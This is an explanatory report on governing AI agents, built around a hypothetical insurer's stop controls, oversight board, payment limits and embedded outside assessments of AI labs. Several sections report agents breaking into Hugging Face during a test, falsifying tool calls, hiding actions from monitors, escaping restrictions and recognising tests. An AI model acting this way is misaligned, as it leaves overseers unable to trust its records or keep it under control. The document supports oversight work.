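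The steward should therefore stop the agents first and escalate afterwards, and one command should stop every agent running the faulty version. If the evidence is weak, the steward could slow the agents down instead. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) recommends slowing agents or holding back their outputs whenever they act faster than the people and software overseeing them can respond. At a tenth of normal speed, the 200 agents would take 500 actions in half an hour.

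### Ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a task | Prevents the agent's next step on one claim | Payments it has already ordered, and other agents with the same fault |
| Freezing queued actions | Holds payments and letters that have not left | Instant transfers and emails already sent |
| Revoking credentials | Cuts off access to the payment, mail and claims systems | Half-finished work, and any access that a system still remembers |
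| Rolling back | Restores earlier data | Anything outside the insurer's systems; it may also erase correct changes made since |
| Compensating those affected | Pays policyholders what they are owed, plus their costs | Harm that money can't repair, such as exposed medical details |

After a faulty update, a steward would first freeze the queued payments and letters, because they are closest to reaching someone, and then pause the agents. Revoking an agent's credentials is better if it ignores the pause or may be under an attacker's control. Staff can wait to roll back changes until they know which records are wrong, but policyholders should receive money they are clearly owed without waiting for the investigation to finish.

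### Why a stop can fail or do harm

Carlucci and colleagues describe about 35 ways in which control of an agent can break down. Several apply directly to the insurer's stop button:

- A system remembers an old login, so the agent keeps its access after someone has revoked it.
- Subagents continue after the agent that started them has stopped.
- The stop command relies on the agent's software to shut itself down, but the software has frozen.
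- The command reaches the wrong agent.
- Another system has already picked up the harmful output, such as a payment file on its way to the bank.

A successful stop can also cause damage. If an agent is stopped after cancelling an incorrect payment but before ordering the correct one, the policyholder gets nothing. The agent may leave the claim locked, so no person can open it. A needless stop also makes people less willing to trust the next one.

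Restarting a stopped agent is also risky. If the bank accepted a payment just before the agent stopped, the claims system may have no record of it, and the restarted agent would pay again. Jarmak recommends recording a unique reference before the payment and reusing it for any retry, so that the bank can recognise the duplicate. Jarmak also describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. The insurer's agents should therefore have no access to the backups needed to undo their work.

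### Rehearsing a stop

The insurer can find many of these problems in advance by stopping test agents in a copy of its claims system. It should interrupt some of them halfway through a payment and others while subagents are still working. It can then determine when the last action took place from the records of the payment and mail systems, rather than from a "stopped" label on the dashboard.

Suppose the agents stop within four seconds, but their logins remain valid for another 15 minutes. In a real emergency, a subagent or an attacker could still use those logins. At the normal rate, 200 agents take 2,500 actions in 15 minutes. If the insurer made the logins expire after one minute instead, the number would fall to about 170.

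Staff should then repair the half-finished claims, restart the agents and check that nobody has been paid twice. Some rehearsals should be unannounced and held while the owner is unreachable, to test whether the deputy answers and the defaults work. The insurer can also use the measured stopping time to work out how long stewards have to decide.

### Powers that nobody holds

A stop button is of little use if nobody knows who may press it. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps in a generic AI laboratory that uses agents to write its own code. They reconstructed the laboratory from legislation and companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and risk reports. For each power, they asked who holds it, what it controls and how that person learns of the result.

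Four duties had no named holder:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires the summaries and the incident reports, so these are more than good practice.

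The analysis also found that a named safety executive could expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit. Its table shows the same executive making general decisions that can restrict deployment, so its claim that no named person had a matching power to restrict is somewhat overstated. The clearer gap is that nobody is named to pull back a model already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any particular company has these gaps, since a company may have assigned the duties without publishing the names. They also do not estimate how likely any failure is. But if a company does not disclose a power to pause, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether one exists.

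They also explain how controls can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Exceptions accumulate, someone removes an alert that has never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the work grows. These changes tend to happen together because they all save time. Suppose the insurer raises its approval threshold from €5,000 to €10,000 to deal with a storm. If nobody is responsible for lowering it again, it may still be €10,000 a year later.

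The insurer should give every such increase an end date and name someone who can reverse it sooner. Expanding an agent's powers could require two signatures, while restricting them requires only one.

### Limits fixed in advance

Even a fast stop may come too late to prevent harm that no single action reveals. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues argued that live intervention has a structural limit. People who intervene in every action lose the benefit of using an agent, but if they look only at overall patterns, the harm may be done before the pattern is visible.

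Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's appointments. It declines several meetings with students, each time for a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, the students lose most of their supervision, which the research leader would never have wanted. Similarly, the insurer's agents might apply a deadline correctly each time they refuse a late claim, but most of the people they refuse might be elderly policyholders who needed longer to fill in the form.

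Baum and colleagues propose that people write down four things before the agent starts. For late claims, the insurer could write:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid storm claims promptly |
| Limits on authority | Never refuse a claim only because it is late |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Illness or age may explain a delay |
| Triggers for calling a person | Late claims from people over 75 rise by half in a week |

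Afterwards, people inspect what the agent did and revise the limits. Live intervention remains necessary, but the triggers determine when it happens.

The philosophical argument builds on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that a system track people's moral reasons. An agent can respond well to immediate reasons, such as a full calendar, and still ignore broader commitments, such as supervising students. Someone has to make those commitments explicit, because an agent cannot be relied on to pick them up from colleagues as a human assistant might.

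Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the limits must answer for harm within their area of responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. Their reason is that this person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying what happened, and the person is blamed only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

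Baum and colleagues accept the objection that a well-written list of limits may create an illusion of control, but reply that their conditions at least make empty paperwork easier to recognise. Their conditions require that people can express their reasons, compare the agent's behaviour with those reasons, and change the behaviour by revising them. They also accept the objection that luck still matters, because nobody can anticipate every case, but say that the person must still give an explanation.

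A more practical limitation for the insurer is that the proposal covers only one person supervising one or more agents. The researchers leave organisations and groups of decision-makers for later work, and they offer no experiment showing that such limits prevent harm. The trigger for late claims works only if someone thought of age beforehand, and even then some people will have been refused before it goes off.

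Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet these conditions, and they suspect that current agents mostly cannot. For the insurer, this would mean leaving refusals to people until tests show that agents follow a revised limit and someone has time to look for patterns in the agents' refusals.

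## Setting up a joint human-AI oversight board

Someone has to write the limits on the insurer's agents and revise them when they prove wrong. The claims manager knows the agents best, but her superiors judge her by how quickly she settles claims. Stewards see one case at a time, while an oversight board can look at all the agents together and has no claims to settle. The board is "joint" if AI systems take part in its work, and the insurer has to decide how much say to give them.

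### What the board decides

| The board's task | Example | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits on autonomy | Agents may draft refusals but never send them | The agents' owner may tighten a limit at any time |
| Decide escalated cases | Whether a burst pipe in an empty holiday home counts as neglect | Stewards decide cases that an existing rule covers |
| Review incidents | Why the refusal of the roof claim relied on an expired policy | Staff pay the policyholder without waiting for the board |
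| Approve changes to validators | Raising the score at which an invoice triggers an alert | The validator's owner repairs faults that don't change what it flags |
| Order a pause | Stopping every agent that uses a faulty model version | Any steward can stop an agent at once |

The board should decide the few cases that no rule covers and turn each decision into a rule. Once it has decided about the holiday home, for example, stewards can settle the next such claim themselves. The board should stay out of daily review, because five people who meet once a month cannot read 86 alerts a day, and trying would leave them no time to investigate why there are so many.

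The board also needs the power to change more than the software. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, people who oversee a whole system can change the task, the staff or the organisation as well as the AI. If stewards miss harmful payments because they are overworked, the board should be able to require a third steward or cut the agents' workload.

*From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article by Rohan Sharma published by the World Economic Forum, suggests a drill for incidents called a "synthetic subpoena", in which managers must defend one high-stakes decision by an agent as if they were in court. If they cannot trace the decision to a stated objective and a human intention, Sharma would take the system out of service. The insurer's managers would have failed this drill over the roof claim, because nobody had intended agents to read expired policies.

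Sharma also wants boards to examine what agents are told to maximise rather than their individual decisions. His example is a purchasing agent that negotiates so hard that it ruins a critical supplier. The advice is good for an insurer whose agents could save money by underpaying claimants, but it would not have helped with the roof claim, where the agent's objective was fine.

The oversight board is also separate from the company's board of directors. Directors are legally responsible for the whole company, including its profits, and as Sharma points out, they cannot outsource that duty. The insurer's directors therefore delegate specific powers to the oversight board in a written charter. They can still overrule the oversight board, but only in writing and with published reasons. Without that condition, they could quietly ignore any decision that cost money.

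### Four existing bodies

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) groups the design choices under five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it needs. The paper compares options instead of recommending a single design.

Technology companies have answered these questions very differently. The table draws mainly on four company documents: Meta's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

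| | Meta's Oversight Board | Google's advisory council | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose other members; a committee of the board selects later candidates | Google chose all eight members | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | OpenAI's board appoints directors to it |
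| Information | Whatever a decision reasonably requires, within legal and privacy limits | Never tested, because the council never met | Notice of actions that could significantly alter the company | Briefings from management on safety evaluations of major releases |
| Binding power | Meta must carry out rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law; policy recommendations are only advice | None | Trustees can choose and remove a share of Anthropic's directors that grows to a majority | Can delay or halt a release |
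| Funding | A trust that Meta set up with $130 million | Google | Anthropic; trustees hold no financial stake in it | OpenAI |
| Removal | Trustees can remove members for misconduct, but not for their decisions about posts | Google dissolved the council after nine days | Large majorities of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent | OpenAI's board can replace members |

Meta's board has the best protection against retaliation, but its binding power covers only individual posts. It also depends on Meta for information. In 2021, the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review. The insurer's board should therefore be able to search the audit trail itself, with its own analyst, instead of asking the claims department for extracts.

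Google ended its council after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The council had no powers, so it had little to rely on once staff rejected its membership. But public acceptance doesn't give a board power. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan for Taser-carrying drones after most of its AI ethics board had advised against even a pilot. Nine members resigned, having no other way to object.

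Anthropic's trustees have much more power, but it is indirect. They can replace directors who approve something reckless, but replacing them takes time and does not by itself reverse the decision. An insurer with a faulty agent needs a board that can change the agent's limits the same day.

OpenAI's committee comes closest to that. Under October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But its members also sit on OpenAI's board, and halting a release does not stop harm that occurs before it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking an internal test. The insurer's board should therefore be able to pause pilots and tests as well as agents that handle real claims.

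### Members and votes

The insurer could appoint five voting members. Two would come from the company: the chief risk officer and a senior claims specialist who does not manage agents. Three would come from outside: a retired insurance ombudsman as chair, a security engineer and a representative of policyholders. The claims manager and the validator's owner would attend and answer questions but have no vote, because the board would be judging their work.

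Members serve fixed three-year terms, and the directors can remove them only for misconduct. The directors set the board's budget for the same three years, so they cannot cut it after a decision they dislike.

Four of the five members have to agree before agents get more freedom. Three can restrict agents, and any one member can order a pause for up to 72 hours. These rules favour caution, but they also let two members keep policyholders waiting if people handle claims slowly and agents could safely handle them in a day. The board should therefore record how long claims take under its restrictions and consider those delays when it reviews a limit.

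### Four roles for AI

A language model can prepare evidence for a board meeting by reading thousands of log entries, more than the members could read themselves, and summarising the incidents that matter. But omissions from the summary can affect the board's decision, and members won't notice that a case is missing if they never knew about it. The board's secretary should draw a few cases at random and check that every claim in the summary links to its source. She signs the file, so she is accountable if it misleads the board.

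A non-voting AI adviser has no career to risk, so it can give an opinion on every proposal, including one that the chair plainly likes. Busy members may simply follow its advice, so they should write down a provisional vote before they see it. The secretary can then count how often the advice changes votes and check whether those changes turn out well. The members remain accountable for the decision because they were free to reject the advice.

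A software validator can block a decision that breaks a stated rule, such as one that raises a limit without an end date. It should never grant permission itself, because a mistaken permission may cost a policyholder her settlement, while a mistaken block usually just causes some delay. The validator should be able to block only decisions that give agents more freedom. If it could also block restrictions, a faulty rule might keep dangerous agents running. The validator's owner is accountable for the rule, and the board is accountable for any block it lifts or leaves in place.

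**Voting.** An AI member would attend every meeting and might apply past decisions more consistently than people do. It might one day make better decisions than the average member, and denying it a vote would then make the board's decisions worse.

The case against giving an AI model a vote on the board is stronger for now. Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions in effect gets an extra vote, and an update can replace the model without anyone appointing a new member. The model may also miss the same problems as the validators whose work it judges. A supplier could hide instructions to the model in a document that goes into the board's file.

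An AI vote would also matter most when people disagree. On a board of four people and one AI system, if each person were independently equally likely to vote either way, the people would split evenly in 6 of 16 outcomes, or 37.5% of the time, and the AI system would cast the deciding vote. Real members agree more often, but they are most likely to split on the hardest questions. After such a vote, the two people who lost could say they opposed the decision, and the two who won could say they had no majority without the AI system. The people who configured the system would be accountable for it, but they would not have considered the case.

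Some organisations have given AI systems formal titles. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi company IHC announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would observe its board meetings without a vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system, SKAI, had joined its board of directors with a vote. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as a minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for it. There is no known public example of an AI system with a formal seat on a board that oversees AI agents.

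The insurer should use AI to prepare evidence, give advice and block unsafe expansions, and leave voting to people.

### Separating powers in software

A more ambitious proposal would build the whole division of powers into the system that runs the agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Anbang Ruan (2026) argues that current agents have a "logic monopoly" because the same agent can plan an action, carry it out and judge the result. He thinks better-behaved models would not be enough, because agents that each behave well alone can still collude. In one simulated economy he cites, 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises although nothing explicitly rewarded deception.

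Ruan divides each task among three branches:

- *Legislation* sets the task's limits and writes them into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written.
- *Execution* carries out the task in a protected part of a computer, within those limits.
- *Adjudication* checks the result before the system releases it or takes any irreversible action. It sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions through rules and votes on a blockchain.

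A charter above these branches defines which behaviour counts as a violation. When the system detects one, it imposes a sanction, changes the rules for every agent, and can take money the offending agent's operator has deposited. If the insurer's system had worked this way, it would have responded to the refused roof claim by adding a rule against citing expired policies for all 200 agents at once.

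This speed is the main attraction, but a bad rule would spread just as quickly. If the new rule blocked every policy whose date the software could not read, agents might stop paying thousands of customers with older, scanned policies. The insurer would want a person to test each new rule on old claims and approve it before agents use it.

The proposal is a working paper from March 2026 that has not passed peer review. Its main example, a financial settlement across several countries, is a case study of the design, not a live deployment. Ruan leaves the large-scale operation of the infrastructure and much of its token's economics to future research. He works for the foundation behind NetX, the blockchain the design relies on, so he has an interest in its adoption.

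Ruan acknowledges that it is unclear when everyone affected would have reason to accept a DAO's rulings. This is a serious gap for the insurer, because a policyholder who loses a dispute needs to know who decided it and how to appeal. The insurer's own structure already separates these powers without a blockchain, and its board can decide disputes in place of the DAO.

### The White House Accord

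On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on controlling advanced AI models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and several other technology leaders attended the meeting but did not sign.

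Each signatory agreed to four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, partly to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

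A committee of directors has an advantage over a body like Google's council because it already has a place in the company's legal structure. The committee's weakness is that directors can be independent of management and still want the company to release its next model before a competitor does.

The auditor's independence is even less clear. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is consistent with the Accord's text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are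 to develop standards together at regular meetings.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The law firm also notes that the Accord refers to companies "deploying" frontier models, a much larger group than those that train them. An insurer that runs agents on such a model could fit that description, but it has not signed the Accord and has no duty to comply with it.

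The signatories have since committed to forming the internal teams and hiring external auditors by 31 December 2026, the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date. The announced milestones don't specify who qualifies as an auditor.

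### Deciding on a payment limit

The insurer's agents for water damage may pay up to €2,000 per claim, and human handlers settle anything larger. The claims manager asks the board to raise the limit to €10,000, which its agents for roof claims already have. She argues that people with flooded kitchens wait nine days for a handler and could have their money within one day if an agent settled the claim.

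The roof agents' record is weak evidence for this, because water damage involves different mistakes. So the insurer ran a trial in which agents drafted settlements for 200 larger water claims that handlers had already settled. The agents got eight wrong, all by offering too much. The validator flagged 44 of 50 seeded tests, or 88%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 94%. The lower end is above 75%, the insurer's standard for giving agents more freedom.

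Members write down their provisional votes, and three favour €10,000. The secretary then shows them advice from two AI validators. The main one recommends approval because the catch rate meets the standard. The other, built on a different developer's model, recommends judging smaller and larger payments separately. The board's analyst recalculates the figures from the audit trail:

| | €2,000 to €5,000 | €5,000 to €10,000 |
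|---|---|---|
| Trial settlements that were wrong | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| 95% interval | 0.5% to 5.9% | 3.5% to 15.4% |
| Seeded tests flagged | 28 of 30 (93%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 95% interval | 79% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| Claims per day | 12 | 8 |
| Handlers' time saved per day | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| Wrong payments the validator would miss | One every 75 working days | One every 8 working days |

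The last row multiplies the number of claims by the share that were wrong and the share of tests the validator missed. For the larger payments, that is 8 × 7.5% × 20% = 0.12 a day. This calculation assumes that stewards stop every payment the validator flags, so the true number would probably be higher.

Only the smaller payments meet the 75% standard. The claims manager has to show that the larger payments are safe enough, and 20 tests are too few for that. The intervals for the agents' error rates overlap, so the difference between 1.7% and 7.5% could partly be chance, but the board doesn't need to prove that larger payments are riskier.

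The savings are too small to justify the uncertainty. Saving six hours of handlers' time a day at €30 an hour is worth €180 a day, or about €1,500 over the eight working days in which one wrong payment would get through. The insurer would lose money if more than €1,500 of that payment were unrecoverable. The claims manager points out that this comparison leaves out the handlers' own mistakes. The chair asks her to measure their error rate before she applies again.

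The board rejects €10,000 by four votes to one, with only the claims specialist in favour. It then approves a limit of €5,000 by four votes to one, the minimum needed to pass. The policyholders' representative dissents because the trial treated the handlers' settlements as the right answers. If handlers routinely leave out the cost of drying out a house, an agent that also leaves it out still gets a perfect score. She is suspicious that the trial found eight overpayments and no underpayments, and wants an independent surveyor to reassess a sample before the limit rises.

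The majority accepts that she may be right about the trial, but replies that handlers would be making the same mistake today, so keeping the old limit would leave people underpaid and waiting longer. She answers that an unhappy policyholder can argue with a handler, while an agent would repeat the mistake in every claim. The members cannot settle this without the surveyor's results, so they make the survey a condition and set an early date.

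The insurer publishes the decision:

> The board has raised the limit for water damage payments by AI agents from €2,000 to €5,000 per claim for 90 days. It rejected a limit of €10,000 because tests did not show that our checks catch enough mistakes in larger payments. A surveyor will reassess 40 settlements within 30 days to look for underpayments, and we will correct any we find. Agents may not pay into a bank account that changed in the past week. The old limit returns if two wrong payments leave our account in one month, or sooner if the claims manager or a board member orders it. One member voted against the increase. She believes the surveyor's review should come first, because the trial could not detect mistakes that our own staff also make.

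The claims manager enters the new limit without an end date, and the payment system rejects the change until she adds one. If the board makes no further decision, the limit returns to €2,000 on day 91.

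## Having outsiders test the oversight system

The insurer's board raised its payment limit for water damage partly because the validator had flagged 28 of 30 seeded tests. The board's analyst checked that figure against the audit trail, but the insurer's own staff had written the tests and kept the trail. If some payments bypass both the validator and the log, the claims manager, the analyst and the board will all miss them.

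The people involved also have reasons not to search hard for flaws. A high catch rate makes the validator's owner look better, and board members who approved a limit would have to admit a mistake if testing showed it was wrong. An outsider does not have these interests, provided the insurer cannot punish them for an unwelcome finding.

### What to test

| Question | What the outsider does at the insurer |
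|---|---|
| Coverage: does the validator see every action it should? | Sends actions through unusual routes and looks for a verdict on each |
| Accuracy: does it flag the harmful ones? | Stages violations that the validator's owner has never seen |
| Escalation: do alerts reach a person in time? | Follows past alerts to a decision and counts those that a later filter dropped |
| Stopping power: does the stop control work? | Orders a stop and looks up the last action in the bank's and mail server's records |
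| Reported figures: are the dashboard's numbers true? | Recalculates them from the original records |

Escalation is easy to neglect because a company can measure its validator without following any alert through to its outcome. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively tested the stages of its monitoring where software summarises alerts and people review them. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many harmful cases the new version misses.

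Most outside testing of advanced AI has involved sending questions to a model over the internet shortly before its release, which cannot show how the developer monitors its own agents. In an embedded assessment, outsiders can examine that monitoring because they work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

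A model may also learn to recognise tests, which makes its behaviour in them less informative. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell when this began or which training caused it.

### The first three assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. Some of the agents' work turned out to be unmonitored, including tasks they had passed to subagents. Simple manipulations also reliably fooled the monitors, even when a monitor had received a warning about them. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

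METR's published account doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reached a reviewer in time. It also doesn't describe any procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a weakness.

METR included the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, but they had no power to approve the public report as a whole.

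The next assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate what its agents had done. They had planned two days on site but stayed for six to settle questions raised by earlier versions of their report.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries. Reading the entries alone would have taken 20,000 hours at one minute each, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that these agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident.

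About 10% of the agents' activity was also missing from the transcripts because their computing environments had reset or their runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had falsified their tool calls, so the recorded commands did not match what had run. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

They still learned a good deal about the agents' motives, such as wanting to find out how the test's scoring software worked. But because some records were missing and others had been falsified, they could not rule out that agents had done other things undetected.

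METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot on OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each organisation. CNA, the Singapore news broadcaster, reported the results in October. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Another could have let coding agents escape their restrictions and use all their user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The insurer should repeat the failed test before accepting such an assurance from its vendor.

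One or two outsiders found serious gaps at each company within three weeks. This is good evidence that outsiders notice things employees miss. It doesn't show how many gaps remain, because each review covered only part of a monitoring system that was still changing.

### The agreements that followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently and give them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon published four areas and seven principles for this work. One principle gives a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

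Anthropic was the first to give METR, an AI safety evaluator, employee-level access to its systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported the arrangement in mid-October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. The arrangement covers six METR staff, up from one in March.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

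| Assessor | Task | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and correct their training | – |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitors again | – |
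| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful outputs. The plan for METR's second test of the monitors was still preliminary.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on their task, assessors can use saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the people who build them. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

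### Who controls what the public learns

The companies can remove some material from every report, but the agreements differ in how much they can remove and whether readers will know.

| Assessment | What the company may remove | What the assessors may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Non-public details it has not approved | Findings within a wider report that does not mark every cut |
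| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms | A detailed report that explains how much the cuts matter |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report, without independently disclosing cuts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports that may explain how cuts affect their conclusions |
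| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

For Anthropic's permanent evaluators, Amodei proposed that the company could remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot if nobody outside the company checks how it uses the term.

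Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce may ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the public report will list what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. But Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

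The rules on talking to employees are stricter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has selected, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for using what employees tell it. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

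Suppose a steward tells the insurer's auditor that at a quarter to five everyone approves the last twenty alerts without reading them. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor could publish this only if the insurer confirmed it or the log showed twenty approvals within a minute. This rule protects the insurer from rumours, but the steward might not talk to the auditor at all if he had to tell his employer first.

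### Scope, capacity and independence

Transluce concedes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the choice of assessors and the programme, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to meet other employees. The lack of standards explains why the terms vary,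 but not why they are narrower than what Altman promised two months earlier.

Outside assessors can have too few people even when they have generous access. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic. He said they would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, and would spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely give outsiders such access voluntarily. The access can be useful even if six people cannot audit the whole company, as long as nobody treats the assessors' silence about a system as evidence that it is safe.

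The clearest threat to independence is that OpenAI decides whom Apollo may interview and which Transluce employees may take part. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the terms the magazine criticises are disclosed in the assessors' own announcements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

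Funding also affects how much assurance outside testing gives the public. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and a workspace. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than an audit would.

The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues reply that an agreement can make evaluators wait before joining a competitor, while many employees can join one immediately. Evaluators under strong enough restrictions could therefore be a smaller risk than employees.

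### Seven choices and a recommended design

In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its assessors have to settle before they begin:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring, security controls and permissions, or the model's alignment with its developer's intentions | At least all three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff or documents | All three, with the access of a comparable employee and a reason for any refusal |
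| How long to stay | A fixed period, until the work is finished, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Which terms apply | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle all four beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow rights to remove information |
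| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board or the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if both fail |

They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. This would have helped after the OpenAI pilot, when readers had only the company's statement that the repairs were complete.

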